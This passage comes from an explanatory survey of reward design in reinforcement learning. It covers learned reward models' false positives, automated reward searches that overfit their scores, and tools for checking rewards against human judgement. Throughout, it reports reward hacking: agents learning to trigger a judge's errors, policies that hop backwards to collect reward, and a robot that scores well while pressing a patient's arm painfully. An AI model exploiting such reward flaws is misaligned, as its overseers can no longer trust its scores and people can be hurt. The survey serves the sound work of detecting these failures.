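When the agent could earn rewards for the instructions in any order, it kept pursuing the reward for the last one, "walk left to the door", without the key it needed to get out. Huang and colleagues treat an agent rewarded only for curiosity as an extreme case of false negatives, since it misses every reward for following the walkthrough. That agent did far better than the agents whose rewards included false positives.

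That comparison depends on the curiosity bonus. Without it, the agent always failed when every reward was missing and always succeeded when the rewards were correct. Missed rewards therefore do little harm only if something else guides the agent. In a related test, the researchers either removed a share of the correct rewards or added small rewards across the same share of the map. The added rewards did more harm, but there may have been many more of them, because a given share of a map can contain many more places than the same share of a walkthrough has steps.

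The errors of real models were harder to interpret. In Crafter, 98% of the rewards from one fine-tuned model were correct on test data. An agent trained with that model and the same strict cut-off scored 11.1, while the same algorithm scored 16.8 without the model. False positives in unfamiliar situations may explain part of the loss. But the fixed instructions also suited the game badly (they did not cover zombie attacks, for example), so even perfect rewards for following them might have lowered the score.

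As a remedy, Huang and colleagues pay each instruction's reward only once, when the similarity passes a high threshold, and reduce it if the model reports success too often:

reward = 1 − share of recent steps on which the model reported success

If the model "recognises" an instruction on 40% of steps, fulfilling it earns only 0.6. In MiniGrid, this reduction for frequent success raised one agent's score from 12.4 to 37.5. Adding a curiosity bonus brought the score to 57.7, but curiosity alone reached 55.5. The combination made a larger difference in Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored 0.267 and curiosity alone scored 0.174. In Crafter, the reduction lowered the score because the player has to repeat actions such as drinking.

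*VLAW* (2026) takes a similar precaution with robots. It counts an attempt as successful only if a vision-language model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. On 40 hand-labelled attempts, this threshold produced far fewer false positives than asking for a plain yes or no.

Evidence from language models trained on programming is more mixed. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied both kinds of error at random. The figures are the highest average test scores reached during training.

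| | 5% of wrong programs rewarded | 50% of wrong programs rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of correct programs missed | 0.892 | 0.878 |
| 50% of correct programs missed | 0.896 | 0.781 |

The paper concludes that its results do not show either error to be generally preferable. The experiment was also not very sensitive. With both error rates at 50%, the reward was unrelated to correctness, yet the score still reached 0.781, so most of that score must come from something other than learning which programs are correct. Most settings were run only once.

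*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, offers a way to reconcile the findings. Random errors mostly delay learning, whereas false positives that a model can find and reproduce lead to plateaus or collapse. A judge's error rate therefore matters less than whether the agent can learn to trigger its errors. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used a Qwen model and most tasks were mathematical. It is still a reason to be cautious about the earlier tests of LCA, RICOL and VLM-RB, which all used random errors.

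False positives do not always teach an agent to exploit its reward. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined naturally occurring gaps in programming tests. False positives made up 8.8% of the rewarded attempts. An audit confirmed that about 48% of the recorded cases were wrong programs. Others involved faults such as a defective test in the stricter set used for checking. The paper attributes the undeserved rewards to selection and found no sign that the model had learned to exploit the gaps.

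### Searches that overfit their score

A search over reward functions, such as Eureka's, adds a second layer of optimisation, which exploits mistakes in the score used to rank the rewards, just as the agent exploits mistakes in the reward itself. Suppose each candidate reward has a 2.5% chance of leading to behaviour that exploits a mistake in the score and ranks above every candidate that doesn't. A search with 80 candidates then has an 87% chance of producing at least one such reward and selecting it.

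People face the same problem when they adjust rewards by hand. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked researchers how they had designed their rewards. All eight teams that described their process had changed the weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) warns that this can lead to *reward overfitting*, where a reward suits one learning algorithm or one version of the environment and works less well elsewhere.

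*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests automated searches under matched conditions, first comparing six published methods and then switching 30 individual design choices on and off. Only four choices clearly helped, including summarised feedback and keeping the version of a policy that scored highest on its own reward during training. Many choices that looked useful in their original papers did not carry over to new tasks and methods.

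Two of the researchers also watched videos of the trained agents and rated how fully each had completed its task. The table shows how closely their ratings followed the benchmark's score (1 is perfect agreement).

| Tasks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Meta-World, a robot arm | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo, simple simulated robots | 0.57 |
| Assistax, robots that assist a patient | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench, a humanoid robot | 0.26 |

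The score can be right even when agreement is low, because a video may not show everything that matters. One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is not visible to a viewer or to a vision-language model that judges from images alone.

For walking and crawling, the score itself was flawed. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. To check that this was not an oddity of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable rewards.

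Held-out checks can detect some kinds of overfitting:

- **New tasks.** The same researchers tuned a search method on four tasks. That method and a close variant ranked first and second across 21 tasks, and they kept those places when the researchers excluded every task used in development.
- **New random seeds.** When Cardenoso and Caarls retrained agents with fresh seeds, the average run of both automated methods turned out worse than the simulator's default reward.
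- **New situations.** *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) actively chooses environments that might expose a flaw. In one case, a nearly empty road with two other cars caused a simulated self-driving car to crash. In tests with a simulated designer, the method found better rewards than choosing environments at random or by apparent difficulty.

None of these checks helps if the score itself is wrong, since a robot that hops backwards can do so on new tasks and with new seeds. New situations are still worth testing because designers make sure that a reward works in the scenarios they have in mind, as *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out. The paper proposes treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted and having the agent act cautiously in situations that evidence doesn't cover.

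### Does the reward rank behaviour as people do?

Muslimani and colleagues measure a reward function directly against human preferences, without training an agent on it. A person ranks several examples of behaviour, a program ranks the same examples by their returns, and the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* compares the two rankings. If there are no ties, it is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

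The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. In the paper's example, a self-driving car's reward function gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes in one drive out of ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer the parked car. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six possible pairs, so the result is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

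A reward function can have a fairly high coefficient and still contain a dangerous mistake, because the coefficient counts every pair equally. The coefficient also covers only the sampled behaviour, and an agent may later discover something that nobody ranked, so Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied sample. Usefully, potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient in endless tasks, provided the compared behaviours start from the same distribution of states.

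Eleven people experienced in reinforcement learning took part in a test of the coefficient. Each repeatedly chose between two reward functions for an agent that must eat and drink in a small grid.

| Information available | Better reward chosen |
|---|---|
| The reward functions | 65% |
| The reward functions and the coefficient | 93% |
| The same, with a chart of the two rankings | 95% |

The researchers decided which reward was better by training agents with three algorithms and many settings, so the answer is less likely to depend on one algorithm's quirks. But they derived the "expert" ranking of 12 episodes from the same measure of success they used to judge the trained agents. The study therefore shows that people make good use of a correct ranking, but not how often real experts would supply one.

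### Reading the code and watching the agent

Reward code makes oversight easier because a person can read it, find the faulty term and change it. Lee and colleagues contrast this with learned reward models, which are hard to correct. A careful reader could have spotted the reversed fingertip term in Eureka's example, and one sentence of feedback was enough to correct Xie and colleagues' reward for lying down.

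The 65% figure suggests that reading a reward function is a weak check on its own. Those functions were simple combinations of whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Even so, 55% of participants did no better than chance when given only the functions, although three made no mistakes. One participant wrote that it is "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" the result. Reward code for a humanoid has far more variables, and its terms can have convincing names, as GPT-4o's faulty orientation factor did.

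Someone who writes a reward by hand usually watches several failed attempts and learns what the reward leaves out. Eureka's automated search can finish without anyone reading its many candidate rewards or watching the resulting behaviour. But a person who has to review only the winning reward and its policy can examine both more carefully. None of these studies compares how well people find mistakes in model-written and human-written rewards, so the net effect of automation is unknown.

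Watching an agent's behaviour reveals problems that are not visible in its reward code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that a vision-language model had been scoring videos in which the camera could not see the outcome. The researchers found the fault by inspecting the videos, and rendered them again. They also found inaccurate task descriptions. A search guided by that model would have treated its scores as evidence of improvement. Human viewers also miss things, as the patient's arm shows, so a reviewer needs measurements such as force and speed alongside the video.
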